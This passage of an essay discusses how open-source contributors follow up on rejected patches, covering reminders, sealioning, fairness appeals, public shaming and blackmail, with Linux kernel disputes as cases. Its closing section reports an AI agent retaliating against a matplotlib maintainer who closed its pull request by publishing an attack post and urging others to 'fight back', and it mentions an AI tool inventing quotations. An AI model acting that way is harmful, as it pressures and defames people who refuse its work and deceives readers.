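| LLVM | Once a week, or every couple of days if urgent | A ping, with reasons if the patch is urgent |
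| Python | After a month with no comment | A ping on the issue, then after another week a post on the core developers' forum |

In LLVM, contributors can ping a patch by posting the word "Ping." under it. The Linux kernel's networking developers consider an email like that rude. They keep a public list showing the state of every patch, so contributors can often check a patch's status themselves. If the status is still unclear, contributors should state their best guess and ask whether it is right. For example, they could say that one reviewer seems unhappy with a certain feature and ask whether to change it and repost. That takes a few minutes longer to write than "ping", but a maintainer may only need to reply "yes".

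The networking rules used to warn that asking for a status update was a good way to have a patch ignored or moved to the bottom of the pile. Kicinski (2023), in *docs*, removed this warning after several contributors let discussions go quiet and only later came back to ask what to do. He estimates that 95% of the time, there is no point in waiting longer once a networking discussion has been silent for a week. The old warning probably kept considerate contributors waiting for replies that were never going to come and did little to stop pushy ones.

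Whether such rules should give exact times is less clear. When Python's developers discussed their reminder rule, Rovito (2013), in *Python Developer Guide*, recalled that as a beginner he had taken "substantial amount of time" to mean a month, and asked for a specific period. Brown was wary of giving one, arguing that review times depend on the release cycle and the complexity of the change, and that a more explicit promise is more likely to disappoint someone.

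It seems possible to satisfy both. A project can set an exact minimum wait before a reminder, because that binds only the contributor, but it can't set an exact date for a review, at least where reviewers are volunteers. Python's developers set a month's wait and don't guarantee that anyone will review a pull request at all. The kernel's general guide is a little odd by comparison, because contributors may send a reminder after one week but should expect comments in two to three.

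A new version of a patch is also a follow-up, and it often takes more of reviewers' time than a ping because it needs another review. LLVM's developers expect authors to acknowledge every review comment and give a good reason for any suggestion they don't adopt. On the kernel's networking list, contributors must address all the feedback and leave at least 24 hours between versions, so that reviewers in every time zone can comment. The Git mailing list's *Documentation* (2026), a proposed addition to the guide for the version-control tool Git, encourages contributors to give reviewers time instead of sending a new version right after each review.

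The networking maintainers also mark a refused patch "Changes requested" if they expect a new version and "Rejected" if they don't. A label like this takes a second to apply, and Ana would have known from it whether to keep working.

None of the four sets of rules limits the number of reminders. In the LLVM mailing list thread *High-Level Code-Review Documentation Update*, a contributor asked what patch authors should do when weekly pings go unanswered for a month or more, which had happened to them several times. Another developer replied that they should basically keep pinging, though he thought the project should document this and perhaps commit to at least acknowledging patches. He also suggested trying other reviewers or the people responsible for that part of the code.

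Someone advised a contributor on the Linux kernel mailing list to resend his patches, because things get lost, and to review other people's patches in the meantime. Six months and three more attempts later, he still had no response. He couldn't review other patches either, because most of them concerned parts of the kernel he knew nothing about. LLVM's policy contains similar advice about earning goodwill through reviews, which is sensible for a regular contributor but not much use to a newcomer with a single fix. The kernel contributor's persistence was entirely reasonable, but after two or three unanswered reminders, it probably makes more sense to try another person or channel than to write to the same people again.

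### Do reminders help?

The best-known evidence that reminders speed up pull requests comes from Microsoft. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how long a pull request should take and sends a reminder when it is overdue. The system sends no reminder if people are still working on the request, and it tries to identify the person delaying it, who may be its author. The researchers evaluated reminders on 8,500 pull requests and reported that completion times fell by more than 60%.

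Microsoft's reviewers, though, are paid and usually work for the same company as the person waiting, so an unpaid maintainer may react quite differently to a stranger's reminder. A shorter completion time also doesn't mean a better decision, since a reminder could prompt a hasty approval. Before writing, contributors could still check, as Microsoft does, whether the usual time has passed, whether anyone is already working on the request, and whether the maintainer is instead waiting for them.

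Reminders can also be unpleasant to receive. "Did you miss my comment or what?", the title of Miller and colleagues' study of toxic GitHub discussions, sounds like a follow-up from someone who thinks the maintainer works for them. The researchers found many entitled and demanding comments, largely from users of the projects. A maintainer who replies to such a comment has to address both the technical question and the suggestion that they have failed in some duty. This plausibly wears people down, and the accounts that pressed the exhausted maintainer of the xz compression tool to hand over control seem to have relied on that. But Miller and colleagues chose discussions because they were toxic and didn't measure exhaustion, so their study can't show how many follow-ups are entitled or how much harm they do.

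### Reasonable messages, unreasonable total

Polite reminders can also exhaust maintainers if there are enough of them. Suppose a project has 150 open pull requests, and each author sends one reminder a week, the rate LLVM considers courteous. If the maintainers take five minutes to look at each request again, recall where it stood and reply, they spend 12.5 hours a week on reminders. If a review takes half an hour, they could have reviewed 25 pull requests in that time.

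The total falls to about three hours a week if each author sends one reminder a month, and rises to almost 44 if every author thinks their patch is urgent and writes every two days. Real maintainers wouldn't answer every message, but they would still have to read them, and authors who got no answer would have a good reason to write again.

The senders in this example may be to blame even though none of them has done anything unreasonable individually. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, and Parfit thought that each of them acts wrongly.

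Contributors who send reminders aren't much like the torturers, who know what they are doing together and have no decent purpose. A reminder may get a bug fixed, and its sender usually doesn't know how many other people are writing that week. It would be unfair to hold each sender responsible for 12.5 hours, but they do have some responsibility for their own five minutes. Anyone on GitHub can see how many pull requests are open, and a contributor who has read a notice saying "we're behind, please don't send reminders before June" and sends one in April is trying to jump the queue.

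The project can reduce the total number of reminders more easily than 150 strangers can. It could publish the state of each request, set a longer interval between reminders, or close the requests that nobody will ever review, though this adds work for the same maintainers. Blame is much easier to assign if one party sends all 150 reminders, which software agents could do with little effort, because that party is then responsible for the total.

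### Sealioning

The word "sealioning" comes from a 2014 strip in David Malki's webcomic *Wondermark*. A woman remarks that she could do without sea lions. A sea lion overhears her and follows her around, even into her home, politely asking her to justify what she said. People now use the word for endless polite requests for evidence from someone no answer would satisfy.

In code review, for example, a maintainer might refuse a feature because it would make the program slow to start. The contributor asks for measurements, and the maintainer spends an hour producing some. The contributor then asks for measurements on older computers, then for a definition of "slow", and then for where the project decided that starting quickly was important. None of these questions is rude or silly, and each takes about ten seconds to write.

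Sealioning is hard to catch with a test based on new content, because every message contains a new question. It helps to count content as new only if it could change the decision. A measurement showing that the feature doesn't slow the program down might change it, but a fourth question usually won't, particularly if the contributor hasn't used the first three answers.

The label "sealioning" is easy to abuse. Newcomers ask a lot of questions because they know least about the project, and a maintainer who has no good reason for a decision may find even the first question irritating. Calling the questions sealioning lets the maintainer avoid answering and makes the contributor look dishonest. Some readers of the comic that the term comes from side with the sea lion, because he had heard a stranger insult all sea lions and wanted to know why.

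Nobody should accuse a questioner of sealioning before giving at least one proper answer. Ana can't be sealioning when she asks what made the later patch a better fit, because nobody has given her a reason yet. Even in worse cases, maintainers don't need the label. They can say "I've explained my reasons and I'm not going to discuss this further", which ends the conversation without any claim about the other person's motives. A sincere questioner may be disappointed but can respect this, and someone who carries on has ignored a clear request to stop.

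### Ana's third message

Suppose Ana asks about the later patch and gets no reply. Two weeks later she sends a short reminder, and the maintainer answers: "The other patch changes ten lines. Yours rewrites the whole date parser, and I can't maintain that. Sorry, I should have told you."

Three days later, Ana could write: "Thanks, that helps. The merged patch still turns 29 February into 1 March, so I've written a four-line fix for just that, with a test. If you don't want it, close it and I won't raise it again."

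Or she could write the next morning: "Thanks so much for getting back to me! I'm just trying to understand. Is there a rule about how long a patch can be? And could you show me any bugs the rewrite would cause? I'd really appreciate another look."

The second version is, if anything, more polite than the first. But the maintainer objected to the work of looking after a new parser and didn't mention a length rule or any bugs. Ana hasn't responded to that objection, and she is asking for another look at the same patch without adding anything new. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because she may have misunderstood, and the maintainer could clear that up in a sentence. If the maintainer had only ever said "not a good fit", asking what bugs the rewrite would cause would have been a fair way to find out what was wrong with it.

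The first version takes the maintainer's reason seriously and asks for much less. It is also consistent with the kernel developers' advice that contributors displaced by someone else's patch should be pleased their problem got solved and get on with their work. The developers add that "Mine was here first" isn't a compelling technical argument. Ana doesn't make that argument, and the merged patch doesn't solve her problem because it mishandles 29 February. If it had handled that date correctly, she would have had nothing to add and should have stopped. The maintainer may still close her four-line fix without comment. Ana would have every right to be annoyed, but she said she would leave it there and should do so.

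## When appeals to fairness, openness and project rules are sincere reasons

So far Ana has argued about dates and patch sizes. When the maintainer closed her patch and merged a regular contributor's, she could instead have written, "You rejected my fix and took the same one from a friend. That's unfair to newcomers." This is a norm appeal, a claim that a decision breaks a rule or value the project accepts. Maintainers may hear it as an attempt to shame them into giving in, and sometimes they are right. But it also contains assertions they can check.

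### Three claims in one complaint

When Ana calls the decision unfair, she is claiming that the project has a norm of treating contributors equally, that the norm covers these two patches, and that the maintainer broke it. Any of these claims could be false, and the maintainer can answer each one separately.

The project's contribution guide might promise to judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. If it doesn't, Ana could look at how the maintainers have treated other newcomers. The maintainer might honestly reply, "We've never promised to ignore who wrote a patch. I give more weight to people who'll be around when it breaks." In that case, the project doesn't have the norm Ana has in mind. She can still argue that it should, but she would be proposing a new policy, not complaining that the maintainer broke an existing one.

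If the project does accept the norm, the norm requires it to treat similar patches similarly. The maintainer says that the other patch changes ten lines while Ana's rewrites the whole date parser, which anyone can check by opening both. That difference matters to whoever has to maintain the code, so the norm doesn't entitle Ana to the same outcome. Appeals to openness often fail for a similar reason, since an open licence doesn't cover which changes a project merges.

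Whether the maintainer broke the norm depends partly on what happened to the other patch before it was merged. Perhaps its author also waited five weeks. Or perhaps he also sent a long rewrite first, and the maintainer asked him to shorten it. In that second case, the maintainer might write, "I'd still reject your rewrite. But I asked him to shorten his and didn't ask you, and I should have." The maintainer would be conceding that Ana got worse treatment, but not that her patch should have been merged.

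A busy maintainer needn't go through all of this. If the patches are obviously different, the maintainer can just say so without settling the project's position on equality.

### Seeking agreement and using leverage

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), contrasted two ways of using language to influence what people do. In communicative action, people try to reach an agreement that each can accept for reasons. Speakers claim, usually implicitly, that what they say is true, that it is right by norms they share with the listener, and that they mean it. The listener can challenge any of these claims and ask for a justification. In strategic action, speakers want a result and will use whatever influence gets it.

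Ana's appeal to fairness is sincere if a good answer would change her mind. It is merely leverage if no answer would matter to her and she mentions fairness because she thinks the maintainer dreads looking unfair in public. That kind of appeal would work just as well against a fair decision. Using fairness this way is close to Klenk's idea of manipulation, which is influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons.

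Wanting the patch merged doesn't make Ana's appeal strategic in this sense. Nearly everyone who complains of unfairness wants something, and people tend to notice unfairness to themselves first. Ana may also sincerely believe she was treated badly and hope that a little embarrassment will speed things up. Most people's motives are more mixed than Habermas's contrast suggests. Readers of a thread can't see those motives, only what she does after the maintainer answers.

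Some complaints are aimed at an audience. *Moral Grandstanding* (Tosi and Warmke, 2016) describes grandstanding as using public discourse for moral self-promotion, out of a strong desire to impress people with one's moral qualities. Grandstanders may also have other motives and may believe everything they say. A contributor who tells 20,000 followers that "any project that ignores newcomers should be ashamed" might care both about newcomers and about being seen to care. That isn't necessarily manipulative pressure, since the contributor may not be trying to change any decision. Tosi and Warmke worry more about the damage to public discussion. They think grandstanding encourages people to pile on and to dismiss opponents, which makes others cynical or drives them out of the conversation.

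They also think that people can often recognise grandstanding from context, such as the speaker's character, tone and history. Flowerree and Satta, in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* (2024), reply that people usually can't. Grandstanders have to sound sincere to impress anyone, online readers often lack the context, and people are quick to think badly of those outside their own group. In one of the paper's examples, Dan keeps telling relatives to recycle and posts furiously about the environment. His brother-in-law Jim can't think of another explanation, so he decides that Dan is an attention-seeker. In fact Dan is upset by what he reads and has no idea how he comes across.

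Flowerree and Satta suggest that people should, by default, avoid concluding that someone is grandstanding, though they allow exceptions, most plausibly for people one knows very well. Otherwise it is better to respond to the reasons someone gives and to object to disrespect that everyone can see. If half of the million people who sign a petition for clean water do it to impress potential partners, probably nobody is harmed. But a million people who send abuse to a stranger over a photo of lunch do harm whatever their motives.

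Their case rests on invented examples and mostly American research into political partisanship, not on a test of how often people misjudge grandstanders. Maintainers and newcomers aren't rival political parties, and a project's archive preserves more context than a social media feed. But a maintainer usually knows much less about a newcomer than Jim knows about Dan. In *Moral grandstanding*, Tosi and Warmke (2017) themselves warn against using their argument as a "cudgel" against people who say things we dislike. If Ana says that the project has merged nothing from a newcomer since March, the maintainer can check that without deciding whether she is trying to impress anyone.

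### Three signs of misuse, and their innocent explanations

Wikipedia's editors call misusing rules "wikilawyering". Wikipedia's essay on wikilawyering, which is advice from editors and not official policy, applies the word to people who use a rule for a purpose it wasn't meant for, or who follow its letter while violating its spirit. For example, Wikipedia forbids undoing other people's edits to a page more than three times in a day. Someone who undoes exactly three edits every day is still carrying on the kind of fight the rule exists to stop. Wikipedia has about 350 policies and guidelines, by the essay's count, so anyone who wants to win an argument can probably find one that helps. The essay describes this as common and fairly minor, and is more critical of people who use the rules to get rid of another editor.

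Software projects usually have far fewer rules, but contributors can misuse them in the same ways. One sign is selective quotation, such as citing "all contributions are welcome" but leaving out the next sentence, which asks people to discuss large changes first. The contributor may have left it out deliberately or may not have read that far. Newcomers may also cite rules that don't exist. Wikipedia's *Don't cite essays or proposals as if they were policy* notes that many new editors take every page in the site's project section for official policy.

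Experienced people also misapply rules. Wikipedia's page on when "ignore all rules" is ignored describes how an experienced editor might respond to a newcomer's mildly offensive remark by linking to the rules on legal threats and on exposing people's identities, which makes the offence seem much worse than it was. According to Wikipedia's page on gaming the system, misusing a rule by mistake isn't gaming. A maintainer can quote the sentence the contributor left out of the rule and see how the contributor responds.

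Another sign of insincerity is appealing to a new norm after each answer. Suppose Ana appeals to fairness and is told that the patches she is comparing are different. She then says that closing hers betrayed the project's openness, and when that fails, that it broke the code of conduct's promise of respect. She may seem to care only about the result. But newcomers often don't know what to call what happened to them. Five weeks of silence followed by "not a good fit" may be disrespectful rather than unfair, and then her last appeal is the accurate one. An answer can also create a new grievance, for instance if the maintainer replies, "I always look at my friends' patches first." Changing norms is more suspicious if she never acknowledges an answer before moving on.

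Contributors may also attack the maintainer's motives instead of the decision, as an AI agent did when it accused a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, of "gatekeeping". Flowerree and Satta point out that remarks like this are insulting and don't help answer the question under discussion. But favouritism is partly a matter of motive, so Ana can hardly complain of it without saying why she thinks the maintainer chose the other patch. She would do better to give evidence, such as "The last nine patches from regulars got a review within a week, and none of the last nine from newcomers did." Someone who has just lost three weekends' work may not word the complaint that carefully.

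Editors can also misuse the label "wikilawyering". Some Wikipedia editors complain that more influential editors use it to avoid considering their claims, and Wikipedia's essay on wikilawyering says that people who have run out of arguments sometimes use it against their opponents. The essay says accusers should explain the charge and criticise the person's actions rather than the person.

### Sage Sharp and the Linux kernel

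Appeals to a norm are especially hard to judge when the project hasn't clearly accepted that norm. In July 2013, in a mailing-list thread about Linux kernel bug-fix releases, someone advised a maintainer to learn to shout at people. Sage Sharp, an Intel engineer who worked on the kernel's USB 3.0 support, replied, with some swearing, that intimidation and verbal abuse were unacceptable, and told the other developers to "keep it professional" (Sharp, 2013). In a further email, Sharp called Linus Torvalds one of the worst offenders and linked to two of his messages as evidence.

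Torvalds (2013) admitted to being harsh, and explained that people ignore gentle refusals. He said developers he hadn't refused clearly enough had redesigned something and been very upset when he still didn't want it. These were real reasons, because false encouragement does waste contributors' time. He then argued, partly as a joke, that people who wanted cultural sensitivity should be sensitive to Finns, a minority whose culture, he said, includes cursing. Sharp hadn't mentioned minorities, so this appeal looks more like leverage than an answer.

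Sharp replied point by point, arguing that Torvalds could reject work bluntly without attacking anyone, and that Sharp had seen him do it. Sharp said Torvalds could also write down what he expected and refuse code from maintainers who ignored it.

Sharp and Torvalds largely agreed about what Torvalds had done, but disagreed about whether kernel developers had a norm against it. Torvalds called Sharp's appeal the "victim card" and said that words like "professional" were a way of enforcing some people's conventions on everyone else. He had a point, in that Sharp hadn't cited any rule the kernel developers had adopted. Sharp's statement that professional behaviour "should be the default" was closer to a proposal than a description. Later that day, Sharp made the proposal explicit, suggesting that developers who wanted civility write a code of conduct for maintainers, and that those who wanted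 to go on cursing document what set them off.

Anyone looking for signs of misuse could have found one in the email where Sharp compared Torvalds to an abuser who picks victims unlikely to fight back, which is an attack on his character. Swearing while asking for professionalism was also somewhat inconsistent, although swearing about abuse isn't the same as abusing someone. But dismissing the complaint because it was angry would have been tone policing, which means objecting to how people complain instead of addressing what they complain about.

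In October 2015 Sharp publicly confirmed that they had left the kernel community. In a statement quoted in LWN's *Sharp* (2015), Sharp described being "technically respected" but unable to ask for personal respect. The kernel had by then adopted a "Code of Conflict", but Sharp objected that it listed no specific behaviour to avoid and that the community had no way to enforce it. In the article's comments, one kernel developer said that about 99% of discussion on the list was civil and the other 1% made the headlines. That 1% is well below the roughly 7% of emails that Ferreira and colleagues classed as uncivil, but neither figure addresses Sharp's complaint, which was largely about what powerful people could get away with.

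In *Linux 4.19-rc4 released, an apology, and a maintainership note*, an email sent on 16 September, Torvalds (2018) apologised to people he had hurt and possibly driven away from kernel development. He called his attacks in emails "unprofessional and uncalled for", though five years earlier he had said he wasn't interested in acting professionally. He said he was taking time off to get help, and the email also announced a new code of conduct for the kernel.

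Torvalds didn't mention Sharp, and there is no good evidence that the 2013 protest caused the change. An update to *Linux kernel dev Sarah Sharp quits citing brutal communications style* says that Torvalds apologised after The New Yorker asked him about his behaviour. The code also didn't end disputes over how the kernel community treats people. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Lead Developer Hector Martin Resigns From Linux Kernel* quotes another developer who left in 2025 as saying he had lost faith in the kernel's approach to managing the community.

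In 2013 the community may not have shared the norm that Torvalds accepted in 2018, so he could have been right then about what the community accepted and still wrong about how to treat people. We can't tell from one case how often dismissed appeals deserve a better hearing. But a moderator who removed Sharp's emails as disruptive would have removed a complaint that Torvalds later largely conceded and a proposal for the kind of document the project eventually adopted.

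### What the wording can and cannot reveal

Suppose two contributors send a maintainer the same sentence: "Your code of conduct promises respect, and nobody has answered me for five weeks." One is hurt, while the other sends it to every slow project because embarrassed maintainers merge contributions faster.

From the wording, the maintainer can see which norm the contributor is relying on, and can check whether the code of conduct promises respect and whether five weeks have passed. The maintainer can also see that the complaint is about something the project did, not anyone's character. The sentence doesn't show whether the contributor believes it, though later messages may show whether they listen to answers. It also doesn't establish that silence from an unpaid volunteer is disrespectful, and people in the project may disagree about that, as the kernel developers did about professionalism.

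The maintainer can send both contributors the same reply: "You're right about the five weeks, and I'm sorry. I'm not taking the patch, because it rewrites the parser." This gives the sincere contributor an apology and a reason without giving the insincere one a merge.

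## When public criticism becomes coercion

Suppose the maintainer never replies to Ana. The project has no other maintainers, so the only person who could hear her appeal is the one ignoring her. She can still describe what happened on her blog, where the maintainer can't close the discussion. A truthful post might embarrass them, and Ana may hope it does, but that alone doesn't make it coercive.

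### Why contributors go public

During a Linux dispute in 2025, the kernel maintainer Theodore Ts'o wrote that maintainers have "very little power", because they can't order anyone to do the work a project needs. That is true of most volunteer projects, but maintainers can still refuse a contributor's work, and a refusal can affect people who have never heard of the dispute. For example, everyone who uses Ana's date library gets wrong dates until the maintainer accepts somebody's fix.

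A complaint inside a project is only useful if someone other than its target can deal with it. Large projects may have senior developers or a conduct committee, though these people have often worked with the maintainer for years, and small projects may have nobody. Public criticism avoids this problem and also helps outsiders. A programmer who reads that a project left a newcomer's patch unanswered for five weeks can choose to work on something else.

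Public criticism can work well without any threat. In February 2026 the news site Ars Technica ran an article that attributed quotations made up by an AI tool to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduced one of the false quotations, chose not to name the journalists, and asked the site for a correction and an explanation. The site admitted what had happened, and its reporter apologised. In a later post under the same title, Shambaugh called this "exactly the correct feedback mechanism" and described the pressure from the site's readers as justified.

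The site lost some of its reputation, but only because readers learned something true and drew their own conclusions. Likewise, a maintainer who has treated contributors badly can't fairly complain when people learn about it and think less of them.

### "Merge this or I will write about you"

Ana may publish a truthful account of the dispute, and she may ask the maintainer to merge her patch. Yet it seems wrong for her to make one depend on the other by writing, "Merge this or I will write about you." Legal scholars call this the paradox of blackmail. In a typical example, a woman knows that her neighbour is having an affair. The law generally lets her tell his wife, and lets her ask him for £1,000, but it is a crime for her to demand £1,000 for keeping quiet.

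Wertheimer's test for coercion doesn't explain what is wrong with Ana's message, because maintainers have no right to be spared truthful criticism. She is still trying to attach a penalty to refusal, but so is a customer who warns that he'll take his business elsewhere.

James Lindgren, in "Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail" (1984), argued that blackmailers bargain with leverage that belongs to other people. The neighbour's wife has an interest in knowing about the affair, and the blackmailer bargains it away for personal gain. Ana would be doing something similar. If her post would save other newcomers from wasting their time, she is offering to withhold it from them in return for a merge. If it wouldn't help anybody, it could only serve to punish.

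Mitchell Berman (1998) explained the wrong through motive. People who think the public ought to know something have a reason to publish it whatever happens to their patch. Someone who would stay silent in exchange for a merge probably isn't publishing for the public's sake, and would be hurting the maintainer without a good reason. The weakness of this explanation is that motives are often mixed. Ana could sincerely believe that newcomers deserve a warning and still prefer a quick fix to a public argument.

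Some libertarians, including the economist Walter Block, conclude that blackmail should be legal because each part of it is legal. Even if they are right about the law, Ana would still be doing something shabby.

Other conditional messages are much easier to defend because meeting the demand would remove the fault that the contributor is threatening to write about. "Tell me why you closed this, or I'll write that you wouldn't say" is mostly a request to put something right, since the criticism is no longer true once the maintainer gives a reason. Merging Ana's patch, however, wouldn't change the fact that the maintainer ignored her for five weeks. A contributor who makes that kind of demand is offering to keep quiet about a fault in exchange for getting what they want.

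English law has a similar idea. Under the Theft Act 1968, a demand backed by a threat isn't blackmail if the person making it believes both that they have reasonable grounds for the demand and that the threat is a proper way to reinforce it. The offence covers only money and other property, so a threat over a pull request probably wouldn't be a crime. But the two conditions still fit Ana's case, because she has reasonable grounds to ask for an explanation but hardly any to demand a merge.

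Security researchers routinely set deadlines for publishing their findings. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. It also publishes the details after a fix, so fixing the flaw doesn't prevent publication. Ana could take the same approach by writing, "I'm publishing a post about this on Friday. Here's a draft, in case I've got anything wrong." The maintainer may feel just as much dread, but they can use the message to correct mistakes, and Ana will publish the post whether or not they merge anything.

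A threat to publish a maintainer's home address, or lies about them, will often be coercive even on Wertheimer's test, because maintainers have a right not to be treated this way.

### Decisions, habits and motives

Once Ana decides to publish, whether her post is fair depends largely on what she criticises. She could write, "They closed a fix for a data-corruption bug and gave 'not a good fit' as the only reason." This criticises one decision, and readers can check it by opening the thread.

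She could also write that the project treats newcomers badly, but one thread can't establish a pattern of conduct. She would need to count how often newcomers got a reason and compare that with regular contributors, since the maintainer may be equally curt with everybody. Such claims are worth the effort because each decision in a bad pattern can look excusable by itself, but they also do more damage when they are wrong.

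If a contributor writes that the maintainer is a petty tyrant who feels threatened by better programmers, readers can't check the claim. The maintainer can reopen a patch or start giving reasons, but can't prove that they aren't insecure. This kind of criticism gives the contributor no honest way to get a decision changed, although it tends to be shared more widely than a table of response times.

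Ana also has to decide what to ask of her readers. She can describe the dispute and link to the thread so they can check whether she is telling the truth. If she writes "Go and tell them what you think," she is asking readers to message the maintainer. If she had 20,000 followers and one in a hundred did so, the maintainer would get 200 messages, nearly all from people who had never used the library, and Ana would be responsible for that volume.

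People with large audiences can cause a pile-on without asking for one. A link with an angry caption may be enough, and after it has happened once, they should expect that it could happen again. They can reduce the risk by quoting what readers need, asking them not to comment in the thread, and leaving out personal remarks. Some readers will pile on anyway, but that doesn't mean people with large audiences must give up public criticism.

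### The Linux dispute over Rust

In early January 2025 a developer proposed code that would let Linux drivers written in Rust use the kernel's direct memory access (DMA) layer. Most of the kernel is written in C, but its developers had accepted Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors, on a trial basis. DMA lets a device such as a disk move data to and from memory without involving the processor. Corbet (2025), in *Resistance to Rust abstractions for DMA mapping*, explains that almost all devices support DMA, so Rust drivers couldn't do much without the proposed code.

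Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the DMA layer, replied, "No rust code in kernel/dma, please". Danilo Krummrich, one of the Rust developers, pointed out that the patch didn't put any code in that directory and offered to maintain the new code separately, so that Hellwig wouldn't have to deal with it. Hellwig formally objected on 28 January. He told the Rust developers to keep such code in their own drivers instead of "spreading this cancer to core subsystems", adding that by cancer he meant a codebase in two languages, not Rust itself.

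The word overshadowed a serious argument. In a later email, Hellwig said that Linux had survived so long because it had no internal boundaries, and that a second language would create one. He praised Rust as a choice for new projects but promised to do everything he could to stop this code. The Rust developers argued that one shared piece of code would be easier to maintain than separate copies in every driver, because if the DMA layer changed, they would have to fix the code only once. Krummrich asked Linus Torvalds or Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior developer, to decide.

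Corbet's account, published on 30 January on LWN, a news site about Linux, is a good example of public criticism that reports a dispute without recruiting for one side. He thought the argument "I don't want to deal with more than one language" would weaken over time, but he explained both positions and didn't ask readers to do anything.

Hector Martin led Asahi Linux, a project that brings Linux to Apple's computers, and maintained the kernel code for Apple's chips. He later said he had learned of the dispute from LWN. On 3 February he emailed the kernel list and added Torvalds to the discussion. He advised the Rust developers that if Torvalds stayed silent, they should merge the code once it was ready. He called Hellwig's objection an attempt at sabotage and wrote of "saboteur maintainers" who were trying to demoralise the Rust developers. He also posted about the dispute on social media.

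Paolo Bonzini, another kernel developer, answered "Hold your horses" and suggested sending the code to Torvalds as a separate pull request. So the internal route was still open, and people were using it. Simona Vetter, who works on kernel graphics code, complained of getting "drenched in gasoline" while trying to put out fires. Dave Airlie, a graphics maintainer, added that "being toxic on the right side of an argument is still toxic".

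On 6 February Martin replied that he was tired of maintainers blocking good projects without a technical reason and of people using words like "cancer" without consequences. He said his polite objections to hostile behaviour in other cases had changed nothing, and ended, "If shaming on social media does not work, then tell me what does". Krummrich, whose code Martin was defending, advised him to keep making good technical arguments calmly and to build relationships rather than damage them.

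Torvalds was harsher, telling Martin that maybe the problem was him, that the process worked despite its faults, and that "social media brigading" made Torvalds want nothing to do with Martin's approach. About 23 minutes later, according to the archive's timestamps, Martin sent a patch removing himself from the kernel's list of maintainers. Martin (2025), in *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS*, wrote that he had no faith left in the kernel's development process. He also gave up leadership of Asahi Linux.

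Two weeks later, on 20 February, Torvalds ruled against Hellwig. He wrote that the new code didn't touch the DMA layer and was "literally just another user of it". In his view, maintainers control their own code but not who uses it. They may ignore Rust, but then they have no say over the Rust code that calls theirs unless they help maintain that code. LWN's *Linus on Rust and the kernel's DMA layer* (2025) reported that the new code would very likely go into the next version of the kernel. Hellwig then stepped down as maintainer of the DMA layer, and LWN wrote that his contributions would be missed.

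### Did the grievance justify the shaming?

Torvalds's ruling upheld an important part of Martin's complaint, that Hellwig had tried to block code he had no authority to block. But it didn't support the accusation of sabotage. Torvalds told Hellwig that he respected him technically and liked working with him. Hellwig's worry about mixing languages was a genuine reason to object, even if it didn't give him a veto.

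It's also doubtful that the shaming produced the ruling. Krummrich had asked for a decision before Martin joined the thread. Hellwig revealed that Torvalds had said privately that he would merge Rust code over a maintainer's objection, and Miguel Ojeda, who leads the Rust work, confirmed that Torvalds had told them both. Publicity may still have hurried Torvalds, who answered publicly only after the row had spread well beyond the mailing list. People in charge also have an interest in saying that public pressure doesn't move them.

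Even if his post did hurry Torvalds, Martin could have applied the same pressure with a fairer one. "A maintainer is blocking code outside his own directory. Is he allowed to?" would have been accurate and rather embarrassing for the kernel's leaders. Torvalds eventually answered more or less that question, and calling Hellwig a saboteur did not help answer it.

Martin's emails to the list weren't blackmail, because he didn't offer to keep quiet if somebody merged the code. But shaming is meant to make a course of action unpleasant, and Vetter complained that much of the unpleasantness fell on other people. Vetter didn't object to calling out broken things and conceded that the kernel community's conduct wasn't good enough, but thought Martin's criticism was so imprecise that the people trying to change things had to spend their time repairing the damage. Vetter also said that contributors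 had privately reported a chilling effect. Outsiders can't check this, but people would be unlikely to report this kind of harm in public.

Some of Martin's critics used the tactics they objected to. Vetter told Martin on social media to "fuck off", stood by it on the mailing list, and wrote that Martin plausibly needed the attention to bring in donations. Martin called this speculation about his motives disgusting. He also said that three maintainers had misapplied the word "brigading" to his posts, and that he had been the target of real brigading by trolls who try to drive people to suicide. Whether the word was fair depends on whether he asked followers to act, or kept posting when he could see that they would. Vetter thought someone with Martin's following couldn't excuse such posts as jokes.

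Martin hasn't changed his mind. In a May 2026 update to *Resigning as Asahi Linux project lead* (Martin, 2025), he says that the abuse and poor management in these communities run much deeper than he had thought. If he is right, the kernel needed more public criticism in 2025, though it would still have been better to aim that criticism at what Hellwig did.

### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib

The matplotlib case began when Shambaugh, a volunteer, found a way to make a small part of the library faster. He measured the gain and wrote up the solution as a "good first issue", a task that maintainers set aside for beginners. He says that describing it took him longer than making the change would have, but the point was to let a new programmer learn how to contribute.

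In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted the change as a pull request. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with very little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who can show they understand the code.

The agent then wrote a blog post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and linked to it in the pull request. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the accompanying comment in a link post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In the comment, the agent told Shambaugh to judge the code, not the coder, and ended, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." In a second post, it listed lessons from the episode, among them that "Research is weaponizable" and that contributors should "Fight back".

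Shambaugh answered in the thread. He explains that he wrote mainly to show other agents that might later read the page how to behave and make useful contributions. The maintainers also looked at the change again and decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to merge from anybody. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog reasonably pointed out that a beginner who did the task would have wasted their time too, and that a technical refusal might have avoided the quarrel. But the maintainers identified the technical problem only after the quarrel had started, and a beginner would at least have learned something from the review.

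The agent apologised in the thread and in another post. It left the original attack online and kept submitting changes to other projects.

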